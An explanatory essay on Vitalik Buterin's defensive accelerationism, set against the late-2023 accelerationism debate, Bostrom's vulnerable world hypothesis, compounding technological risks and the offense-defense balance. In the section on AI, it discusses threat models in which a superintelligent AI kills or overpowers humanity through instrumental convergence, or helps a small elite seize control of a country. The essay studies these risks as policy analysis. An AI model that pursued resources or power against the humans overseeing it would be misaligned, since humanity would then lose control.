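# Defensive accelerationism (d/acc): where caution should apply when technologies compound risks, concentrate power and outrun regulation

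## What is defensive accelerationism, and what was it a response to?

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is the view that technology should advance quickly but selectively, with priority for tools that protect people and do not hand control to a few. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, named the view and set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), during a public quarrel over how fast companies should build artificial intelligence. He has revised it since. The view also covers medicine, computer security, public debate and physical infrastructure, but Buterin finds the hardest questions in AI.

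### The dispute of late 2023

Six weeks earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) had argued for faster technological progress in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He lists three sources of economic growth: more people, more use of natural resources, and better technology. He expects only technology to last, because populations in developed countries are falling and resources are limited. He argues that markets guide this growth. As goods get cheaper, people have money left for other things, and their new demand pays for further invention. He calls this upward spiral the "techno-capital machine", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Land. He expects AI to help prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics, so he calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". 404 Media highlighted his list of enemies, which includes existential risk, the precautionary principle,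 tech ethics and risk management. A critic at Fortune (2023) read the manifesto mainly as a defense of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism.

Andreessen's language overlapped with that of effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that technology, above all AI, should advance as fast as possible. The movement had gained followers over the preceding months, and Buterin refers readers to a summary by a proponent who writes as "Beff Jezos".

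People on the other side wanted to slow AI, pause it or place it under a single authority. They feared that a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, could kill everyone or take control for good. One of their proposals was a multinational consortium that would build such a system on the world's behalf. Buterin thought that if the consortium succeeded, it would have a natural path to becoming a minimal world government. His worry was reinforced that same month, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and would not explain its reasons in any detail until employees threatened to quit en masse. The company's structure was supposed to keep profit from overriding safety, but Buterin wrote that in practice it gave power to five unaccountable people acting on secret information.

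Buterin agrees with the accelerationists on a great deal. On a chart of life expectancy, the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Great Leap Forward are dips in a much larger long-term rise. He thinks American drug regulators delay approvals far too readily, and he considers it risky to slow even one sector of an economy because the others depend on it. He disagrees with Andreessen about whether society should deliberately steer technology. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades in which concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments to fund the research. Andreessen could answer that competition among manufacturers explains much of the progress in solar panels, but the ozone layer is harder for him to account for because its recovery required a treaty.

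In a 2024 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Buterin used a picture of a boy on a road to explain how his view differs from accelerationism and pessimism. In the accelerationist's version, a bear is chasing the boy and a bright castle lies straight ahead, so he only needs to run. In the pessimist's version, the bright castle is beside or behind him and a dark one lies ahead. In Buterin's version, the bear is still chasing the boy, but the road forks, with one castle at the end of each branch, so he has to keep moving and could take the wrong branch.

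Buterin also suspected that the safety camp had misjudged what the public would accept. In nine online polls, varying the platform and the proposed monopolist, he asked whether people would rather give one body a monopoly on advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or delay it by ten years for everyone. Delay won every poll, seven of them by at least two to one. He admits that the samples were small. They were also self-selected, and people who follow a crypto founder online probably distrust monopolies more than most, so the polls are weak evidence about the general public.

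### An older idea with a political condition added

D/acc builds on an older idea, differential technological development, which means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones so that protection arrives first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in the early 2000s, and in 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at the University of Oxford developed it into a general principle for steering innovation. The order matters even if the same technologies all arrive eventually. Suppose two techniques are on their way, one for designing new viruses and one for producing a vaccine against any virus within a month. If the vaccine technique comes first, the world can cope with the other when it arrives. If it comes second, there may be years in which a small group could start a pandemic that nobody can stop.

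A government or funder can change the order by delaying the dangerous technique or speeding up the protective one. In 2023 Buterin focused almost entirely on speeding up protection. He told effective altruists, who try to direct money and effort where they do the most good, that d/acc was a rebranding of their idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He presented it to followers of e/acc as a more selective branch of e/acc.

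D/acc is more than a rebranding of differential technological development. State surveillance of every citizen to catch people making viruses could satisfy that principle as Bostrom's followers usually state it, because it would reduce a risk, but it would not satisfy d/acc.

### What the letter stands for

The "d" stands for four words, including "defensive" and "decentralized." Defensive technology makes attacks harder or less damaging. An air filter is a nearly pure example, because it removes a virus from a room whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and it is hard to hurt anyone with one. Decentralized technology works without a central party that everyone must trust. One example is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The holder of a digital passport can use one to prove to a website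 that she is a unique citizen of some country without revealing which citizen she is.

Democratic technology helps groups make decisions together. Pol.is, an online tool, gathers opinions on a contested question and identifies points on which otherwise opposed groups agree. "Differential" refers to choosing between closely related technologies. For example, one AI image tool turns a single prompt into a finished picture, while another lets an artist and the software revise a draft together, with feedback at each turn. Buterin would rather develop the second kind. By January 2025, he was using the full phrase "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*).

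Buterin uses a chart to sort defensive technologies into four spheres. He first separates the world of atoms from the world of bits. He divides the world of atoms by size, into the large objects people usually have in mind when they talk about defense and the microscopic ones of biology. He divides the world of bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that a thief who breaks into a digital wallet is in the wrong, so he classes that problem as cyber defense. People who disagree about politics will also disagree about which posts are misinformation, so he puts such cases in a separate category, information defense.

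| Sphere | What an attack damages | Technologies Buterin names |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, large scale | Buildings, supply chains, communications | Missile defense, satellite internet, tools for living without long supply chains |
| Physical, small scale (biological) | Human bodies, by way of pathogens | Air filtering, wastewater monitoring, open-source vaccines, cheap rapid tests |
| Cyber | Computers, accounts and networks | Security chips in phones, browsers that isolate applications, hardware-based login, zero-knowledge proofs |
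| Information | Beliefs and judgments | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings in crypto wallets |

Information defense has to draw on many people's judgment, since a central judge of truth would defeat the purpose. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter), attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction. In a prediction market, people bet on what will happen, and the price is a running estimate of the probability.

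Buterin's 2025 essay illustrates how these defenses would work together with a short story about a pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists sequence a new virus, a software update lets pocket air testers recognize it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility will follow within weeks. Filters and ventilation already remove much of the virus from indoor air, so most people do nothing special until a tester detects it. About 60 percent of the population put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive, which is enough to keep the outbreak from sustaining itself. The 60 percent figure comes from the story, not from a model, but the story shows how the effects of several partial defenses multiply, so that none of them needs to be compulsory.

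In the same essay, Buterin added an axis to the chart, from "survive" to "thrive". He had come to feel that his hopes for the future were separate from his list of defenses, but he argues that both draw on closely related science. Solar panels and batteries support economic growth and also make communities physically more resilient. Cheap medical imaging could help treat small blood clots and also serve brain-computer interfaces. His most ambitious example links viruses that linger in the body to Long Covid, then to Alzheimer's disease and perhaps to aging in general, though he qualifies it with "if true". The solar example is much better supported. It also has a practical advantage, because people buy cheap power but seldom pay for protection against a disaster that may never come.

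### Mountains, steppe and the argument by subtraction

Buterin uses geography to connect defense to freedom. Switzerland devolves large powers to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he reports that many residents do not know who their president is. Mountains help make such loose government possible because they keep neighbors from quickly overrunning the country. The highland peoples of Zomia, in Southeast Asia, whom the scholar James C. Scott studied, stayed outside the reach of states for similar reasons, and water protects islands in much the same way. Buterin treats the Eurasian steppe, which has no such barriers, as the opposite case. Where defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. New technology can provide some of the same protection as mountains.

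He applies the same reasoning within a society. The more secure people's computers are, the less reason the police have to invade privacy to catch hackers. Fast vaccines remove much of the motive for punishing people who spread a disease. With good tools for blocking and for spotting scams, people have less reason to fight over censorship.

This argument rests on a few well-chosen places, and Buterin's own writings contain material against it. He concedes that where central power is distant, local strongmen may be free to steal and oppress. In 2025 he added that he did not mean the kind of defense that lords and castles provided in medieval Europe. Castles were excellent defensive technology, but they also helped their owners dominate everyone outside the walls. Because defensive technology protects whoever holds it, it supports freedom only when many people hold it, so decentralization has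 to be a separate requirement.

In 2025 Buterin argued for combining all the parts of d/acc by considering what would happen if each were removed. Without defense, d/acc becomes a decentralized form of e/acc. That may prevent dictatorship by one feared group, but attack remains easy, so eventually either a catastrophe occurs or someone takes power by offering protection and never gives it up. This approach also does not help if AI systems come to overpower humans in general.

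Without decentralization, safety has to come from central control. Buterin cites an extreme version, Bostrom's thought experiment in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that streams video and audio for machines to interpret. Buterin objects that the center is often the source of the danger. He gives three examples from the Covid pandemic: the possibility that research funded by major governments caused the outbreak, the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and the backlash against vaccine mandates. The second example is the strongest, since scientists still dispute the first and the third concerns a cost of coercion more than an error about the danger.

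Without acceleration, people give up the benefits of growth, and any agreement to hold back tends to break down anyway because whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead. Buterin allows that restraint can work for a time, as it has so far with nuclear non-proliferation. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has more confidence in restraint. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) cites asbestos, DDT and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, and concludes that people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even enormously profitable ones. His cases show that a society can abandon a technology permanently. But a country that kept building advanced AI might gain power over the countries that stopped, which did not happen with asbestos.

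### AI as the exception

Buterin thinks AI may belong with the origin of life and the rise of humans over other primates, because it is a new type of mind that may overtake ours. Most dismissals of AI risk, he says, group AI with a much larger class of inventions, such as the printing press, the telephone and the airplane. People feared those inventions too, and the pessimists were wrong, but we can infer little about a new type of mind from our good record with tools.

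Buterin's gravest worry is that AI could cause human extinction. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with no one able to interfere, so a superintelligent AI could come into conflict with humans without being built to harm them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average, but he also warns against trusting any long speculative story too much. He put his own estimate of a terrible outcome at about 10 percent in 2023 and 8 or 9 percent in 2024.

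Buterin worries about even a benevolent superintelligence. In Iain Banks's science fiction, superintelligent Minds look after humans very well but make all the important decisions, which Buterin thinks reduces people to pets. He suspects that competition alone would lead to this, since societies that let machines decide would outperform those that insisted on human control. Nielsen finds that plausible but too broad, noting that humans still run the world chess championship even though computers have been far better than people at chess for years.

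Buterin also worries about tyranny. Old empires had limits because the ruler could not watch everyone and needed soldiers willing to obey. OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar tools could let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, subdue an entire country.

Many accelerationists reply that rival AIs would keep one another in check. Buterin is unsure that the balance would hold, and a toy calculation shows that it depends on how AI capability grows. If one AI starts out twice as capable as its rival and each improves at a rate proportional to its capability (dx/dt = kx), the lead stays at two to one. But if more capable systems are also better at finding improvements, so that each improves at a rate proportional to the square of its capability (dx/dt = kx²), the leader's capability reaches infinity when the rival's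 has only doubled. No real system behaves like that, and nobody knows which curve AI will follow.

Buterin would first build AI that serves as a tool and responds to a person at every step. He would then pursue closer links between people and machines, including brain-computer interfaces, and eventually a merger of the two. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, suspects that the hope for a merger is futile.

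### How people received the essay

Both camps liked the essay, which was rare. Wiblin noted that Andreessen and an account devoted to warning about AI doom had each shared it with approval. Fortune (2023) covered the 10,000-word piece as a sign that Buterin's influence now extended well beyond crypto, and a writer for the crypto news outlet Unchained thought it more nuanced than the positions it was responding to. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, opened a program for companies working on defensive technology, with an option to invest $250,000 in each.

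Wiblin also offered Buterin a less flattering explanation, that perhaps everyone was pleased because he had not taken a side. Buterin replied that the choice is not only about how fast to go, since engineers can also ask what to build and officials can ask what to reward. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't settle how incentives should change. Buterin holds that the pursuit of profit will not pick the right directions by itself, and Nielsen remarked that he never specifies which changes to the market would.

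People who work on AI safety raised the objection that moved Buterin most. They said that better air filters and safer software are a fine program for the next fifty years but may come too late if superintelligence is five years away. In 2023 he had offered no specific way to slow the development of dangerous technologies. By 2025 he was prepared to support legal liability for harm and, if that proved too weak, a way to temporarily cut the world's supply of computing power. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports that in November 2026 he judged a slowdown in the growth of AI data centers "quite net good", partly because it would leave more time to strengthen defenses against cyberattacks and biological risks. But he has not accepted central control as a way to gain that time. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his objection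 that a closed race for superintelligence could centralize decisions even when safety-minded companies lead it.

### Four conditions that call for care

Risk stacking occurs when one innovation makes another more likely to cause harm, or weakens the defenses against it. For example, mail-order gene synthesis makes it easier to create a new pathogen, which frequent air travel then makes harder to contain. Explosive innovation is technological change so fast that several powerful capabilities arrive before institutions have adapted to the first. Neither is a d/acc term, but Buterin discusses both problems in other words.

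Power concentration means that a small group gains control that others cannot contest or reverse. A ruler with robot soldiers and cameras on every street may well have such control, but a company with a large market share does not as long as its customers can still leave. A regulatory gap is a danger that existing rules do not cover, or cover without binding the actors who matter most. Buterin gives the example of a government that exempts its own military from an AI safety law.

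## How do new technologies compound one another's risks?

New technologies compound one another's risks in four main ways. One technology can make another easier to misuse. It can also give more people a capability that only a few had. One failure can disable several defenses at once. Fast change leaves people less time to find and correct their mistakes. A regulator who reviews inventions one at a time can miss these risks because each invention may look acceptable by itself.

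### Cheaper misuse

Nuclear weapons have stayed rare partly because their ingredients are hard to make. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), counted only nine nuclear-armed states. He would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant would make bombs easier to build. Laser enrichment is harmless by itself, but it could remove the obstacle that has kept an older technology rare. Bostrom doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would justify that risk.

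Other enabling technologies have much broader uses. *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk* (2022) argues that people already run more risk from their own technology than they can sustain, so anything that speeds up technology in general, such as quantum computers that simulate physical systems, adds to the danger. It also notes that the same simulations might help reduce risks. As it stands, the main argument is too broad, since it would count against almost any general research tool, including those that vaccine makers use. The case against laser enrichment is stronger because it concerns a specific barrier and a specific weapon.

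A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an enabling technology can raise the risk from others. Suppose three technologies each carry a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 97 percent over one year (0.99^3) and about 40 percent over 30 years (0.99^90). Now suppose a fourth technology triples each yearly chance but is harmless by itself, so an assessment of it alone would put its risk at zero. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 30 years falls to about 6 percent (0.97^90).

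### More hands

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had then found an easy way to set one off, by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea, and eventually any science student could have built a bomb. A government could ban glassmaking but could not collect all the glass that already existed. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Even if only one person in a million would destroy a city given the means, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion.

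In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) express this worry as a formula. They ignore motives and assume that every person or organization with access to a dangerous technology has the same small chance, p, of causing a global catastrophe in a given year. With n such actors, the chance of at least one catastrophe over T years is 1 − (1 − p)^(nT). If there are 100 actors and p is one in 100,000, that chance reaches 95 percent after about 3,000 years.

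Shovelain and Turchin then let the number of actors grow exponentially, reasoning that falling prices let more people afford the equipment. With the same p, the accumulated chance of catastrophe climbs from 1.4 percent to almost 99 percent in ten years. They call this a "dangerous decade" and suggest that it could begin as early as the 2020s. Making p ten times smaller delays the climb by only about five years. In another version, each actor's technology also becomes more dangerous over time, and the chance rises from negligible to nearly certain within about two years.

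These numbers are not forecasts. The paper is an unfinished draft with the writers' queries still in it, including one about the central equation. For their table, Shovelain and Turchin multiply the number of actors in the final year by the total number of years, as if all those actors had been there from the start. They also say the number of actors doubles every two years, but their formula multiplies it by 2.7 in that time. With both errors corrected, the climb takes sixteen or seventeen years instead of ten.

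The curve is still steep after the correction, because exponential growth in the number of independent risk-takers produces a steep curve whatever the details. It is less clear that the assumptions fit the real world. Nobody has measured p. Part of the evidence for rapid growth is the falling price of reading DNA, but making a virus requires writing it. Shovelain and Turchin note that a smaller catastrophe might halt technological progress before a larger one became possible, and that they left out interactions between risks. They also left out defense. D/acc is largely an attempt to make defenses such as better vaccines and safer software reduce p as fast as n grows. If that happened, the danger would accumulate at a steady rate instead of being concentrated in one decade.

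Bostrom's own reasoning implies a weaker link between the number of actors and the danger. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to commit mass murder might reduce the risk from easy-to-use weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. Halving the number of attackers would hardly help if one were enough to end civilization, and would change nothing if it took far more than exist, so the number matters most between these extremes.

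The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger from small groups is growing. In a reply to Bostrom, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims the trend already exists. His objection is less reassuring about a sudden discovery like the one Bostrom imagines Szilard making, because no data series would show the danger until people had started using the discovery.

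### One failure, several defenses

People often use several defenses, hoping that one will catch what the others miss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a city has three defenses against a pandemic and each fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1 percent of the time. But suppose a shared cause, such as a long power cut, defeats all three 5 percent of the time, and they otherwise fail independently. Then all three fail together about 5.1 percent of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), about fifty times as often.

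A fourth defense on the same power supply would barely reduce that figure. Giving one of the original three its own generator would cut it to about 0.6 percent. Making an existing defense independent can therefore be better than inventing another one.

Some of the defenses in Buterin's story about a pandemic in 2042 would do better on this test than others. An attack on computer networks could delay the update for the air testers and the instructions for the vaccine, but masks and air filters would keep working. Decentralization helps when people use different systems, but thousands of independent owners can still all install the same flawed program.

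The sociologist Charles Perrow described a related problem in his theory of "normal accidents". When the parts of a complex system depend tightly on one another, small failures can interact in unforeseen ways and cause a disaster, even if each part seems to be working as intended. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies the theory to AI, using the example of a highly optimized global supply chain that a minor disruption could bring down. Chin treats biological weapons built with an AI model's help differently, because the path from the model's capability to the deaths is fairly direct and conventional risk management can look for places to interrupt it.

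One disaster can set off another, as when Hurricane Harvey led to industrial accidents in Texas, but it is much harder to say how strongly global catastrophes would reinforce one another. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* turns five scenarios for the years to 2075, including a world war, a climate disaster and a runaway AI, into curves for 19 indicators such as economic growth and trade. In the model, the world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years, but several close together can cause a depression with no visible recovery in that time. If the catastrophes also amplify one another modestly, three to five of them are enough to start a decline toward extinction. The strength of that amplification is assumed, so the model shows only what would follow if the assumption were true.

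### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom asks what would happen if no ordinary defense worked against a new technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball destroys the civilization that draws it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, or more exactly, that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

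Three features define the semi-anarchic condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing forbidden things. States also have no dependable way to solve problems that require them to cooperate when their security is at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim it is true.

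Besides the easy bomb, a second kind of vulnerability arises when powerful states have strong reasons to attack. During the Cold War, missile submarines helped keep the peace because neither side could expect to destroy them all in a first strike. A technology for tracking submarines could remove that protection and make existing nuclear weapons more dangerous. A third kind arises when many people each gain by doing a little damage. Bostrom's example is a hypothetical version of global warming in which the same emissions raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius.

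He considers several remedies that would work in some cases, such as restricting materials, discouraging dangerous research and screening laboratory staff. Only two measures would protect against most of the possibilities. States would need to police their populations so effectively that almost nobody could prepare an act of mass destruction, and a global authority would need to be able to stop the states themselves.

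Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. It is the source of the "freedom tag" that Buterin criticizes. When software spots something suspicious in the video from someone's tag, an officer at a monitoring station reviews it, speaks to the wearer and can send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. A dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, so he suggests that governments might have to build the system in advance and keep it on standby.

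Bostrom does not recommend this. He says his paper offers no overall judgment, and he lists serious dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology captured it, people might never be able to try an alternative. Stronger control at home could also make wars between states worse, as he thinks it has in the past.

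The calculation about the three defenses strengthens Buterin's objection that the center is often the source of the danger. A surveillance authority would be a shared cause of failure, because if everyone depends on it for protection, its mistakes and abuses affect everyone at once. Buterin also warns against milder, often overlooked forms of central control, such as the secrecy that shields food and vaccine makers from public scrutiny.

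Bostrom had already conceded much of this. They disagree about whether dispersed defenses could replace the panopticon. Bostrom says that differential technological development cannot solve the problem if protection remains much harder than destruction. Buterin's program of filters, tests and vaccines could plausibly work against a new virus, but it offers little against a bomb that anyone could build from glass and metal. Nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible, so Buterin's objection is a strong reason not to build the panopticon now, but it does not refute Bostrom's hypothesis.

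Some of Bostrom's narrower proposals would restrict freedom much less. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. This would centralize one dangerous step without monitoring most people. It would still conflict with d/acc's preference for decentralization, and supporters would have to weigh the power those companies gained against the attacks they could prevent.

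### Less time to correct mistakes

In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, expecting an explosion of 6 megatons. They had assumed that only one of the two types of lithium in it would react, but both did, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists could learn of their mistake from the explosion only because the mistake was survivable.

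Twelve years earlier, scientists on the American bomb project had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations correctly ruled it out. Bostrom asks what they would have done if the calculations had left a 1 percent chance of ignition and ten more years of study could have settled the question. He thinks they might have gone ahead because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. How long scientists can spend checking depends on their rivals as well as on how hard the science is.

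Explosive innovation would create this problem in many fields at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The paper illustrates this by speeding up the events of 1925 to 2025 tenfold. At that pace, the United States would have dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after launching the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

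If technological change went ten times as fast, people would still think no faster than they do now, and many institutions would keep to their usual schedules. Forethought compares this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything sped up equally, including thought, history would take the same course in less time.

The forecast is based on the growth of AI research labor. Forethought estimates that each year the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold and the models use it about ten times as efficiently, so the work they can do grows about 25-fold. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year. Forethought considers it likely that AI systems together will do as much research as humans within two decades. Even in its conservative scenario, their work then grows ten-million-fold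 over the following ten years. Forethought calculates that a century of progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in total research effort, and raises this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

That allowance is a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Forethought accepts that drug trials and particle physics experiments would slow some fields, but argues that mathematics, computer science and computational biology could still raise the average rate of progress. This supports the forecast about total progress, but it should worry supporters of d/acc, because if designing a dangerous virus is mostly computation and testing a vaccine mostly means waiting for patients' results, the attacker's work speeds up more than the defender's.

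Explosive innovation would also let the other mechanisms operate together. Forethought expects cheaper gene synthesis to reduce the skill needed to make biological weapons, and it considers swarms of insect-sized drones and much larger nuclear arsenals possible in the same period. Even a defense could add to the danger, because a nuclear power that expected its rival to develop a reliable missile shield might attack before the shield was ready. Forethought predicts the yearly risk of a global catastrophe would be significantly higher for many years. It also says societies could prepare by tracking new pathogens, storing protective equipment and installing ultraviolet lights that disinfect indoor air.

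### Would going faster shorten the danger?

An accelerationist can reply that the world is already dangerous and the safest course is to get through this period quickly. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) formalizes this argument. Faster progress reduces the time spent at each level of technology. It also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk can therefore rise at first and then fall as technology advances, and acceleration brings the safer period closer. In a 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

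The arithmetic of hazards shows why. A hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains, hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). Suppose, again with invented numbers, a dangerous period lasts 30 years with a hazard of 0.02 a year. The total hazard is 0.6, which gives a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. If progress goes twice as fast and the yearly hazard stays the same, the period lasts 15 years, the total hazard is 0.3, and the chance falls to 26 percent.

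But the yearly hazard may rise with the pace. If both double, the total is 0.6 again, so acceleration doesn't reduce the risk. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* made this point with Bostrom's urn, arguing that faster growth draws the same balls sooner without changing the chance that one is black. If the hazard quadruples when the pace doubles, the total rises to 1.2 and the chance of catastrophe to 70 percent. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration raises the risk from new experiments when the hazard grows more than in proportion to their pace. That might happen if leaders have to make a century's decisions in a decade, as Forethought describes.

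Economic models give different results depending on what they assume about protection. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that faster growth raises the hazard in a world run by AI where nothing is done to reduce the risk of extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that faster science is very probably beneficial overall. The safer future that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe depends on governments spending some of the new wealth on safety, and they make exceptions for sufficiently extreme policy failures.

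The order in which technologies arrive also complicates the case for speed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers whether a superintelligent AI that shared human goals should arrive before other dangerous technologies, so that it could help people survive them. But hurrying to build one would leave less time to make sure it shared those goals, which might cancel the benefit or increase the total risk.

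Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument concerns acceleration across all sectors at once. D/acc speeds up only some technologies, and aims to lower the hazard as well as shorten the dangerous period. This works only to the extent that people can develop protective technologies separately from dangerous ones. Bostrom suggests imagining that elastic bands connect some of the balls in the urn, so that drawing one pulls out others. Vaccine research may be like this, since some of what scientists learn about how a virus escapes the immune system could also help someone design a more harmful virus.

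## How can one tell whether a technology favors defense?

A technology favors defense when it makes attacking harder relative to defending. This depends on what people are trying to protect, what resources each side needs, how soon defenders adopt the technology, and who else has it. The same tool can help defenders in one place and attackers in another, so it is hard to identify the protective technologies that d/acc would speed up.

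In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any division between them would probably dissolve within a decade. Clancy, a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes this view in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) and replies that several years of separation could be worth a great deal if AI is about to transform society. If he is right, sorting useful technologies from harmful ones does not have to be perfect or permanent, as long as it gives protection a lead of a few years.

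### Comparing costs in a particular contest

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. Political scientists first used the idea to explain wars over territory, and they often measured it in money. If a state must spend $3 million on its army to defeat a neighbor that spends $1 million on defense, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found two hidden assumptions in this definition. The first is that the ratio is the same at every level of spending, so $6 million would just overcome $2 million. The second is that an attack either completely succeeds or completely fails.

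Garfinkel and Dafoe instead use a function, F(A, D), for the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Success could mean square miles captured or computers disabled. An analyst can then fix the amount of damage and ask how much the attacker must spend for each dollar of defense, or fix the ratio of spending and ask how much damage the attacker will do.

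One can define the balance between offense and defense relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. Because the balance describes a particular contest, a tool used in several contests can have a different effect in each. For example, cheap drones might help a small army stop tanks and also help an assassin reach a president.

For d/acc, a technology favors defense if, for each dollar defenders spend, attackers must spend more to do the same damage than they would without the technology. A Big Think article on d/acc likewise describes the core question as whether a technology shifts the balance toward defense. A vaccine that takes three months to develop may still leave attackers with an advantage, but a smaller one than if it took a year.

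Besides money, Garfinkel and Dafoe count the forces each side commits and the welfare each side gives up as costs. Welfare often matters most but is hard to measure. A lockdown takes little of a health ministry's budget but places a heavy burden on everyone else, so a comparison of budgets would make it look like a cheap defense. Air filters may cost the ministry more, but they let people carry on with their lives.

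Whether a technology favors defense also depends on timing. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote the founding article on the subject in 1978, counted the advantage of moving first as part of the balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe, like most later scholars, set that advantage aside to study how effective each side's spending is. That makes sense for armies facing each other across a border, but it leaves out much of what makes a pandemic dangerous. Someone who releases a virus chooses when to do it, and even a very cheap vaccine can't help the people who die before it is ready.

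Experts can also misjudge how well a defense will work. In 2019 a large panel completed the Global Health Security Index, which rated countries on their ability to prevent and contain epidemics, and Covid tested those ratings within months. Clancy reports that Omberg and Tabarrok (2022) found almost no correlation between the index, or its component scores, and outcomes such as excess deaths. Countries where people trusted one another tended to do better, as did those whose governments carried out policies well, but neither finding was robust. This suggests that a list of defenses is a poor substitute for evidence that people will use them well, though one pandemic cannot show that preparation is useless.

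### More investment can reverse the advantage

Garfinkel and Dafoe's main finding is that the balance can change direction when both sides invest more, even if neither gains better technology than the other. Their model of software security shows how. Suppose a program has ten undiscovered flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them independently, and each unit of effort uncovers one. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed, which security specialists call zero days.

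If each side makes e units of effort, the attackers find e flaws, and the defenders have missed a fraction (10 − e)/10 of them. The attackers can therefore expect e(10 − e)/10 usable flaws. That is 1.6 when each side makes two units of effort, 2.5 at five units, 1.6 again at eight, and zero at ten, because the defenders have then found every flaw.

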